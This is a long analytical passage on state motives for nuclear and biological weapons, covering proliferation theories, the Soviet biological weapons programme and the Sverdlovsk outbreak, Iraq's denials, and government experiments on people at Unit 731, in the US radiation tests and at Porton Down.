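The domestic politics model attributes the bomb to people inside the state who benefit from having one, and Sagan's main example is India. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, but India did not start a crash programme or consistently seek protection from a nuclear power. Instead, its politicians and scientists argued about whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb but allowed preparatory work. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped that work. After Sarabhai died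 in 1971, the scientists who favoured a bomb began lobbying Prime Minister Indira Gandhi.

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, during a recession and a national railway strike. The defence minister reportedly had ten days' notice and the foreign minister had 48 hours, and nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would affect their war plans. Gandhi's public support rose by a third within a month. Sagan admits that nobody knows for certain why she agreed to the test, but a government mainly worried about China would hardly have waited ten years after China's first nuclear test and then left its defence ministry out of the discussion.

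France is the main case for the norms model, in which a state builds the bomb to show what kind of state it is. French leaders started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded it in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is usually said to have prompted the programme by teaching them not to rely on the United States. Several other European countries, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, faced a similar Soviet threat and had the means to build a bomb, but never did. The loss of its old rank set France apart. De Gaulle told a strategist who had sent him a book on nuclear doctrine that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

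Concern for standing can also discourage states from keeping nuclear weapons. When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. By then the NPT had changed how a new arsenal affected a state's standing, and keeping the weapons would have associated Ukraine with North Korea and Iraq. Sagan thinks this, along with Western money and the threat of economic penalties, helped persuade Ukraine to give them up.

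A later reply, *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, argues that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns underlie both. This is plausible for France, whose leaders would have cared less about their country's rank in a safer world. It is harder to apply to South Africa's mining engineers. The dispute makes little difference to the assumption of purpose, because no government in these cases built its bomb for the good of humanity.

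### How weapons find their sponsors

The Indian and South African cases fit a pattern that scholars first described in the American and Soviet arms industries. In Sagan's summary of this view, the idea for a weapon comes before any need for it. Scientists in a state laboratory think of a new weapon, partly because the problem is exciting and partly because it will bring in money, and then look for a branch of the armed forces that could use it. Together they win over politicians, often by describing foreign threats in the most alarming terms.

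Defenders of the security model answer that such interests settle only the details, such as whether a country has 500 missiles or 1,000. The stag hunt suggests that they can also lead a country to arm when it otherwise would not. Suppose that arming brings jobs, contracts and promotions worth 1.5 to the people who make the decision, whatever the rival does. Arming alone is then worth 4.5 to them and mutual restraint only 4, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An inspector's report from abroad cannot reverse this, because the added incentive to arm is domestic. Jervis likewise expects peaceful states to find cooperation especially hard when a military-industrial complex wants weapons for their own sake.

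### Weapons for use at home

States can have an additional motive for building chemical and biological weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, calls it regime security. Earlier studies explained these weapons mostly by threats from abroad. According to his abstract, reprinted in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), a government that lacks political legitimacy may also use them for repression at home, as events in Syria showed.

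A study of two Syrian chemical attacks, one with nerve agent in 2013 and the other with chlorine in 2014, found that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a strong reaction abroad, so other states should see little point in having them. Kosal (2019), in *Article Review 114*, asks why, in that case, governments have started to use them again. Part of the reason may be that a weapon of little use against a trained army can still terrify a town. That would not explain two other recent cases Kosal mentions, a Russian attack in Britain and the North Korean killing of the leader's half-brother in Malaysia.

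When a ruler's motive is regime security, *s* has a different meaning. If he counts only the harm to himself and his circle, his share may be close to zero even when all the victims are his own citizens. Disarming the neighbours would not help, because he is not arming against them. A treaty that makes every state safer from attack may therefore have no effect on the rulers who worry most about revolt.

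### States as protection rackets

The explanations so far treat dangerous weapons as a failing of states that exist for other purposes. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly gave a harsher account in his 1985 essay *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. He compared the rulers of early modern Europe to racketeers, who sell protection against dangers they create themselves. These rulers fought rivals abroad, crushed competitors at home and taxed the population to pay for both. Tilly argued that the institutions they built to do this grew into the modern state, which nobody had designed to serve the public, let alone humanity.

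The comparison fits nuclear rivalry well, because each government says it needs its missiles to protect its citizens from the other's.

But Tilly's history also explains why states improved. Rulers had to bargain with their subjects for taxes and soldiers, and the subjects won courts, parliaments and some control over the army in return. A state that began as a racket may have become something better, provided that it still needs its people's cooperation.

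Luke Kemp, who blamed "Agents of Doom" for catastrophic hazards in a criticism of Bostrom written with Cremer, has made the broadest version of the case. His BBC essay of that name traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power", as quoted in a notice by CSER, his research centre at Cambridge. His 2025 book *Goliath's Curse* covers the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. In an interview about the book, *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr 2025), he describes the state as a group that uses violence to monopolise a territory's resources. He says that people are generally cooperative, but that a few who are unusually narcissistic, ruthless and manipulative compete for wealth, arms and status. As they take more, he argues, society becomes fragile, until a war, an epidemic or a change in the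 climate makes it collapse.

Kemp is right that very few people chose to build the bomb and that they worked in secret. His explanation by personality is weaker. If ambitious and ruthless people run most states, their character cannot explain why France built a bomb and Sweden did not. He also says that collapse often left ordinary people better off, and that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. But healthier skeletons are not proof that the collapse itself made people better off. When a population shrinks, the survivors have more land each, and their gains leave out the people who died in the upheaval.

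His remedy is democracy, including citizens' juries with power over dangerous industries. He argues that no jury would have let fossil fuel companies hide what they knew about the damage their products cause. This may be true when the hidden harm falls on the jurors themselves. It is less likely to hold for a weapon that promises them safety by endangering foreigners, and the record of democracies is not encouraging. The United States, Britain, France and India were all democracies when they first exploded a nuclear device. In a poll taken after the Indian test, nine in ten of those who had heard of it said they were proud. Democracy can raise *s* by making a government care about all its citizens, but that concern does not extend to people in other countries.

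### Reasons to expect restraint

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz answered these fears most confidently, arguing in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He reasoned that leaders want to survive and to keep their countries. In a conventional war, each side can imagine winning with few losses, but no leader can expect that when attacking a country that could destroy several of their cities in reply. A fairly small force is enough to make that threat if it is sure to survive an attack. On this view, the weapons themselves provide the enforcement missing from the prisoner's dilemma.

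Rival states still compete under deterrence. Jervis explains that if war is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes "chicken", in which each tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Leaders then have a reason to look reckless, and sometimes to be reckless.

The absence of full-scale war between nuclear powers, which Waltz could cite, is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Sandberg supposes that a crisis like that of 1962 occurs once every 69 years and has a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, which gives a risk of about 1 in 200 a year. He doubts that the true figure is much below 1 in 1,000. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years is about 67 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 in 200 and 92 per cent at 1 in 1,000, so the record so far would be unsurprising in either case. Over a century, however, the chance of nuclear war is 39 per cent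 at the higher risk and about 10 per cent at the lower.

The argument that self-interest restrains states is stronger for weapons that would kill everybody. Sandberg notes that governments have looked for biological weapons they could control, because exterminating humanity has no military use. A state has territory, taxpayers and rulers to lose, unlike a cult that wants the world to end. Self-interest gives less protection against accidents, and governments have not always insisted on weapons they could control. The Soviet Union, for example, worked on contagious agents, including smallpox.

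States also do a great deal of good, some of it for the whole world. They supply courts, clean water and vaccines, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that rid the world of smallpox by 1980. By the same arithmetic, a selfish state will pay a cost *C* for a worldwide benefit *B* only if *s*·*B* is greater than *C*. With *s* at 0.04, it would turn down any project that returned the world less than 25 times its cost. Smallpox eradication passed this kind of test easily, because it was cheap and allowed rich countries to stop vaccinating their own people. Other protections may be well worth having even though no government is willing to pay for them alone.

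### The most dangerous combinations

Jervis predicts that weapons will cause the most trouble when attack is easier than defence and a state's neighbours cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Worst case: even peaceful states may strike first | Rivals alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe |
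| Preparations look different | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may pay | Safest case: no need to threaten anyone |

He thinks most of history belongs in the top right cell. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because generals wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. Nuclear missiles on undetectable submarines belong in the bottom right. They can punish an attacker but cannot destroy the other side's submarines, so each side can have any number without forcing the other to respond. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would move the world to the bottom left, where the danger is much the same as in Bostrom's "safe first strike".

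Biological research fits poorly in the top row, because a laboratory that studies a pathogen to make a vaccine looks much like one that studies it to make a weapon. A contagious disease also spreads its harm across the world, which keeps *s* low. Nuclear weapons can destroy more in an hour, but their owners expect to be among the first to suffer, so they have some reason to be careful. For both reasons, selfish states should be worse guardians of biological research than of nuclear weapons.

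The states to worry about are those that fear sudden destruction, those whose weapons laboratories answer to a few people, and those whose rulers fear their own citizens. No single policy suits them all, and Sagan warns that the remedies can work against each other. An American promise to use nuclear weapons in an ally's defence may persuade the ally not to build its own, but it also shows every other government that great powers rely on such weapons.

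## Secret biological weapons programmes under a treaty ban

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on governments to tell the truth about their own laboratories because it has no inspectors to check. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies this gap as a fundamental problem of biological disarmament. Members exchange yearly declarations about some of their research, but nobody can compel a government to send one or to fill it in honestly.

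The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and the list of members. It also violated the convention from the day the treaty took effect, running the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had.

### A decision made before the signing

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its programme, and the Americans destroyed their stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had already disarmed, proposed a treaty. The Soviet government opposed the treaty at first, but changed its position in 1971 and signed it on 10 April 1972.

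By then the Soviet Union had already decided to break the treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony to the US House of Representatives, says that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the very end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), his co-author on the main history of the programme, places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The papers that would settle the date are still secret. So are the leaders' reasons, which historians have had to piece together from interviews with scientists who were not present when the decision was made.

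Zilinskas attributes much of the Soviet programme to a biochemist named Yuri Ovchinnikov. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and until 1964 Soviet biologists could not openly teach it. By 1970 they were far behind their Western colleagues. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he was well placed to ask for it as an adviser to the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and fund his favourite laboratories. This closely fits the pattern Sagan described, in which a weapon's advocates look for a sponsor.

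The military sponsor was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of his colleagues thought it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Others worried about American strategic superiority and about China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov won over the doubters partly by claiming that the Americans had only pretended to stop their work and had moved it into universities and private companies.

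Many people inside the Soviet programme believed that the United States was still making biological weapons, as the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at regular briefings. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged Soviet suspicions by feeding false information to Soviet intelligence. For a time after Nixon's announcement, they claimed that a secret American programme continued. Officials in Washington ended the deception by mid-1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that it had not influenced the Soviet decision, although the officials may not have known everything that did.

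The security dilemma partly explains the Soviet programme, because the United States really did end its own biological weapons programme and this failed to reassure the Soviet side. It explains less about the people at the top, since Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme had ended. The Soviet programme's military value lay in surprise, and its secrecy made it useless as a deterrent.

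### Biopreparat and the people who knew

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. It did some genuine civilian work and could hide within the country's large biotechnology industry. But it secretly reported to the 15th Directorate, the part of the Ministry of Defence that ran the weapons programme.

*Biopreparat*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes about 40 facilities to the organisation. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 for the whole programme, including those of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

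Many accounts put the Soviet programme's workforce at about 60,000. The number comes mainly from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He was senior enough to make an informed estimate, but nobody outside Russia has seen staff records for the whole programme, least of all for its military laboratories. The figure also depends on who is counted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Biopreparat's staff divided their time about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes. It is reasonable to say that the programme had tens of thousands of employees, but not that 60,000 people knowingly made weapons.

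Very few of the people in the Soviet biological weapons programme knew the whole plan. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were illegal for the Soviet Union. Even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions or how the armed forces meant to use what Biopreparat produced. According to Leitenberg, a small group of senior scientists, the 15th Directorate and the officials who oversaw the arms industry kept the programme going.

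A Soviet diplomat could therefore deny the programme in good faith. This complicates the assumption that states will be candid, because a government can report truthfully only if its own officials tell it the truth. The Politburo knew the programme existed, but Leitenberg says military officials habitually lied to it as well.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

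The official story shaped the response to the outbreak. Newspapers and posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints south of the city confiscated and burned it. But the false explanation did not prevent all useful measures. Doctors gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. The KGB took away the hospital records.

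The story was plausible because part of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it south of the city that spring. The story also had respectable supporters abroad. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been asking to investigate since before 1986, and in 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States to present their evidence. They reported 96 human cases, saying that 79 people had caught the disease by eating infected meat, of whom 64 died, and that the other 17 had caught it through the skin and survived.

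Meselson and three colleagues who attended the meetings thought the physicians had made a plausible case, though they wanted more evidence. That year he discussed the outbreak in a newsletter article, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which also urged both superpowers to open their biodefence laboratories to each other's scientists. He had good reason to be wary of American accusations. Earlier in the decade the Reagan administration had accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying a toxic "yellow rain", and Meselson had helped show that the samples were bee droppings.

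After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and his colleagues were able to visit Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993. Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from the 1979 autopsies. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, Meselson (1993) told specialists in chemical and biological defence that this evidence showed the victims had breathed in the spores, which the Soviet account of contaminated meat could not explain.

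To find out where the spores had come from, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues rebuilt the case list without the missing hospital records (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, *Science*, 1994). They started with a government list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation. They compared it with gravestones, autopsy notes and surviving hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They dropped three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. Including 11 survivors, they counted 77 cases.

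The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. They mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 60 of the 66 had been within a narrow strip about four kilometres long. Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory, was at the strip's northern end. Three of the other six patients had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into the strip.

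Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped to establish the date. They were army reservists who had begun daytime classes at a base next to the laboratory on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. The city's airport records show that between those two dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of that day. During the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings. The six villages where animals had died lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

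The same cloud had killed people and animals, which is why the livestock deaths had seemed to support the official story of infected meat. The timing also counts against that story. The earliest animal deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human case, though other papers mention two earlier losses without a documented diagnosis.

The team could not explain why nobody under 24 was among the victims, and did not learn what the laboratory had been working on or how the spores got out. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine. Because a vaccine laboratory could also have had an accident, the map is strong evidence of where the disease came from but much weaker evidence of a treaty violation.

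The Soviet physicians' death toll of 64 was very close to the 66 in the *Science* paper. Officials had counted the dead fairly accurately but lied about what killed them. Outsiders eventually exposed both the lie and the failure of control that led to the leak, but they needed access to the city, local doctors who had saved evidence and, above all, victims. If a secret laboratory never has an accident, there are no victims or medical evidence for outsiders to investigate.

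### Two defectors and two presidents

By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had collected a good deal of evidence about the Soviet programme, and in 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC. Western leaders did not act on the evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Most accounts date his defection to late 1989, though Zilinskas gives March of that year.

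Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly told President George Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Secretary of State James Baker that it did not exist. Leitenberg says that Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew it did. They show that the leadership had been discussing the programme since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems", and that the discussions included a proposal to destroy the stockpile but keep the rest of the programme.

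Gorbachev's record is evidence against the hope that better leaders would solve the problem. He did more than any other Soviet leader to reduce nuclear and conventional weapons, often against the wishes of his generals. But in these months he was losing control of Eastern Europe and parts of his own country, and he needed the support of hard-liners. Whatever his reasons, he lied to other governments while negotiating other arms agreements with them.

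His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention. In May of that year a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible for the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he was the local party chief at the time. He promised to shut the programme down and dismiss the officers who ran it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither.

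A new president may also withdraw an admission that other governments rely on. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia's official position became that the Soviet Union had only ever done defensive research.

### Inspections without cooperation

The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in all the visits to Soviet, Russian, American and British facilities that followed Pasechnik's defection. His chapter in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (Kelly, 2002) explains why the visits resolved so little.

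The first British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of important rooms. At another, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during the visits, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

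A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991. It found derelict production lines and abandoned storage bunkers from before 1969, and claimed the Americans were keeping them in reserve.

In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia signed a statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement, that allowed visits to non-military biological sites at short notice and set up working groups to discuss military sites. The first exercise under the agreement was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The British and American observers had to ask the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong.

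During further visits in 1993 and 1994, there were disputes over where one site ended and another began. Visitors had to give up one of their four permitted visits to enter a neighbouring institute. They still found evidence of biological activity since 1975 that did not fit the civilian explanations, including production plants built to withstand attack. Kelly concedes that they never found a "smoking gun".

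Russia demanded visits in return, partly to divert attention from itself. In early 1994 its inspectors went to two plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thinks the company's anger contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

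The talks failed because Russia refused to open its military laboratories. Russia bears most of the responsibility, but Western governments also had other business with Moscow that seemed more urgent or more likely to succeed, and they let the matter drop. The last document in the process was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, which the Americans never answered.

The Soviet case weakens the idea that inspection alone can stop selfish governments from cheating. Getting caught deters a government only if a penalty follows, and here the penalty was small. The United States and Britain caught the Soviet Union violating a treaty that all three were responsible for, but kept negotiating with it.

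### Iraq's denials

Iraq's biological programme came under much stronger pressure. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the UN Security Council demanded this after the Gulf War. The Council also sent inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), with wider powers than any arms treaty provides. Iraq at first denied having a biological weapons programme, then admitted only to some military research that it called defensive.

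The inspectors could not find any weapons, so they looked at what Iraq had bought. Suppliers' records showed that it had imported far more of certain laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used, and Iraqi officials could not explain where the excess had gone. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing supplies for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme, but still denied having filled any weapons with biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads.

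Kelly, who also inspected Iraq, writes that Iraq and the Soviet Union both denied everything until a significant defector came forward. This gives the inspectors in Iraq slightly too little credit, since their work on import records produced the first admission a month before Kamel defected. A government can't easily destroy records held by foreign suppliers. But checking those records works best against a country that has to buy its equipment abroad, and it would have achieved much less against the Soviet Union.

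In 2002 Kelly thought it "remotely possible" that both countries had ended their programmes. Iraq, at least, apparently had. After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and abandoned the rest of the programme in the mid-1990s. Part of the case for war had come from an Iraqi defector, code-named "Curveball", who later admitted inventing his story of mobile biological laboratories. Iraq had lied for years about its weapons, so hardly anyone believed its truthful denials, and the defector's claims were readily accepted.

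### Programmes that nobody has found

Suspicion arose long before any government admitted the truth:

| | Official denial | First outside suspicion | What forced the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak | 1979–1992 | Press reports in 1980 | Russian journalists and a change of government |
| Soviet programme under the BWC | 1975–1992 | Intelligence and the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Defectors, foreign pressure and a change of government |
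| Iraqi programme | 1991–1995 | Suspected before inspections began | Import records, then a defector |

All of these programmes were eventually discovered, so they may make concealment look harder than it is. South Africa, another member of the BWC, also ran a secret programme, and most of what the public knows about it emerged only after apartheid ended. A government that stays in power and avoids military defeat and serious accidents has a better chance of keeping its programme secret.

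The size of a secret programme also affects how likely a defector is to expose it. Pasechnik and Alibek, the two defectors who did most to expose the Soviet programme, left within 17 years of the convention taking effect. If 60,000 people had worked there throughout, that would be roughly one such defection for every 500,000 years of employment. At the same rate, a programme with 500 staff would have about a 2 per cent chance of losing an important defector in twenty years.

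This is only an illustration. The Soviet Union made it very difficult to leave, most of the programme's employees knew too little to expose anything, and other people from the programme also defected. Even if the rate were ten times higher, the chance of exposure would be only about 18 per cent. If new methods allow a small team to do what once took a large institute, fewer people will be in a position to expose future programmes.

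The BWC has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), and there is no good evidence of hidden programmes in most of them. Many have no obvious use for biological weapons. The United States and Britain, which once had large programmes, opened some of their sites to Russian visitors, who found nothing that proved a current violation. The record shows that a large and important state could cheat for many years without having to admit it, but it cannot establish how common cheating is.

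### Who accuses whom today

In its annual report on arms control compliance, the U.S. State Department (2025) judges that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the BWC. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and points to continuing renovation at a military institute outside Moscow that once worked on weapons. Russia has never listed its military sites in its yearly declarations.

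The report also finds North Korea in violation. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the report's claim that the country has a "dedicated, national-level" offensive programme. The finding on Iran is less certain. American officials believe Iran has not given up its intention to work on such weapons, but they find it hard to tell permitted research from forbidden research and do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered officials to keep the option open. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the State Department is concerned about Chinese military research on toxins and other biological agents that could have weapons uses.

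All four governments have rejected such accusations. When the State Department published an earlier edition, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it contained no conclusive evidence and dismissed it as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Iran called similar American charges groundless in 2001, North Korea denied in 2015 that it was making biological weapons, and China says it has never had an offensive programme.

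Russia's objection about the evidence has merit, because the public report mostly states conclusions that readers without access to secret intelligence cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made the same complaint about an earlier edition. The finding on Russia is still more credible than the others, because outsiders have confirmed the Soviet programme that Russia is accused of continuing, and Russia could answer much of the charge by opening the military laboratories it has kept closed since the 1990s. Its refusal does not prove guilt, since governments also keep genuine defence research secret, and an innocent government might not want foreign officers in its laboratories.

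The United States has had the same difficulty. Rissanen (2002) describes three secret American biodefence projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. The government had reportedly left them out of its yearly declarations, and some experts thought they broke the treaty. The Defense Department replied that the work was defensive and therefore legal. Defensive and offensive research look so alike that even an honest government can seem to be hiding something.

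In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that the United States and its allies were breaking the BWC through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he offered no documentary evidence. Since 2022 Russia has also claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons, which Ukraine denies. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation, and that the UN Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry that November.

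The dispute flared up again in June 2026 when, according to Kommersant, the departing US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026) reported a Russian general's claim that this material proved Ukraine had violated the BWC. But the BWC allows research on pathogens for peaceful and protective purposes, and public health laboratories everywhere do such research. To show a violation, Russia would need evidence that the laboratories were trying to make weapons.

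Russia's record of making such accusations is also poor. Leitenberg says that the Soviet Union spent decades accusing the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and that every charge was a fabrication. The United States has made doubtful accusations too, including those about yellow rain and mobile laboratories in Iraq. With no inspectorate to settle such disputes, other governments have to judge each claim largely by who is making it.

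## Weapons tested and used on people under the state's own control

The assumption that a state will care for the people under its control matters most for preventive policing. It covers ordinary citizens, prisoners, patients, soldiers and anyone living in territory the state occupies or administers. Dictatorships and democracies have both failed to provide that care, although only the dictatorships set out to kill whole communities.

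### Unit 731 and the American bargain

In the 1930s the Japanese army set up a biological weapons unit, later known as Unit 731, in occupied Manchuria. Staff under its commander, the military doctor Shiro Ishii, deliberately infected prisoners, most of them Chinese, and killed those who survived. Historians believe about 3,000 people died in the experiments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. paid Unit 731 members for data* (2005). The unit also spread disease in Chinese towns, probably killing many more people, but nobody has a reliable count.

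After the war the American occupation authorities gave Ishii and his staff immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. Two memoranda written in July 1947 by Brigadier General Charles Willoughby, the occupation's intelligence chief, show that the Americans also gave cash and other rewards, more generously than historians had realised (Japan Focus, 2023). The Tokyo war crimes tribunal never tried the unit's crimes.

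The American government bought the data because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union. Edwin Hill, an army scientist who reviewed the material that December, wrote that scruples about human experimentation would have prevented Americans from obtaining it in their own laboratories.

The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for biological warfare in 1949, and Western officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. Much of the testimony was true, but the Soviet government had a record of false accusations. The American files stayed closed for much longer. In 1999 a senator was still arguing for a bill to declassify records on the Japanese army, with an exception for documents that might damage relations with another country (Congressional Record, 1999). In 2002 a Tokyo court acknowledged that Unit 731 had waged biological warfare, but it refused compensation to the 180 Chinese plaintiffs.

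### Patients, prisoners and miners

American officials also authorised experiments on their own citizens. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome published the names of hospital patients whom government-funded doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. A congressional report had described the injections in 1986 but attracted little attention. After Welsome's reporting, President Bill Clinton appointed a committee of fourteen private citizens and ordered federal agencies to give it access to their files, including secret ones.

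The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 experiments that the US government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers, much like those in research today, and probably did no physical harm. But some tracer studies raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would now accept, and in several other studies patients died soon after receiving large doses. Researchers also irradiated the testicles of prisoners, who could hardly refuse freely.

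Doctors injected plutonium into 18 patients to learn how to protect workers building the atomic bomb. Officials then concealed this from the patients and their families, partly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

Rules on consent existed at the time. Senior officials at the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department discussed them early in the Cold War, and in 1953 the defense secretary issued a memorandum based on the Nuremberg Code, the standard for human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. The committee found little evidence that the memorandum reached the people who ran experiments at bomb tests.

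The government did more damage through neglect. From the 1940s to the 1960s, federal scientists studied the health of men who mined uranium for the weapons programme. The air in the mines contained far more radon, a radioactive gas, than experts knew to be safe. Officials neither required ventilation nor properly warned the miners, and at least several hundred died of lung cancer. According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, which sets out the government's reply to the committee, requiring ventilation and warning the miners would probably have posed no threat to national security.

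Clinton apologised in October 1995. The government settled with the families of 16 of the plutonium patients. The committee also recommended paying 52 people in two other sets of experiments, but nobody knew who they were. It did not think money was necessarily the right remedy for people whom researchers had used without consent but not injured.

The committee judged that the radiation itself had probably done less harm than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed (quoted in American Institute of Physics [AIP], 1995). This is plausible for the tracer studies, but hard to accept for the miners.

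### A death at Porton Down

On 6 May 1953 scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical weapons research establishment, put the nerve agent sarin on cloth covering the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old air force engineer. He lost consciousness within half an hour and died later that day, according to the University of Kent's *Cold War at Porton Down*. A coroner held the inquest in secret, citing national security, and recorded a verdict of misadventure.

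The Independent's *Porton Down volunteer 'unlawfully killed'* reports that Maddison was one of 349 volunteers in tests meant to establish the lethal dose. His family say he believed he was helping to find a cure for the common cold. After Wiltshire police began an inquiry in 1999, the Lord Chief Justice ordered a second inquest, and in November 2004 the jury found that he had been unlawfully killed.

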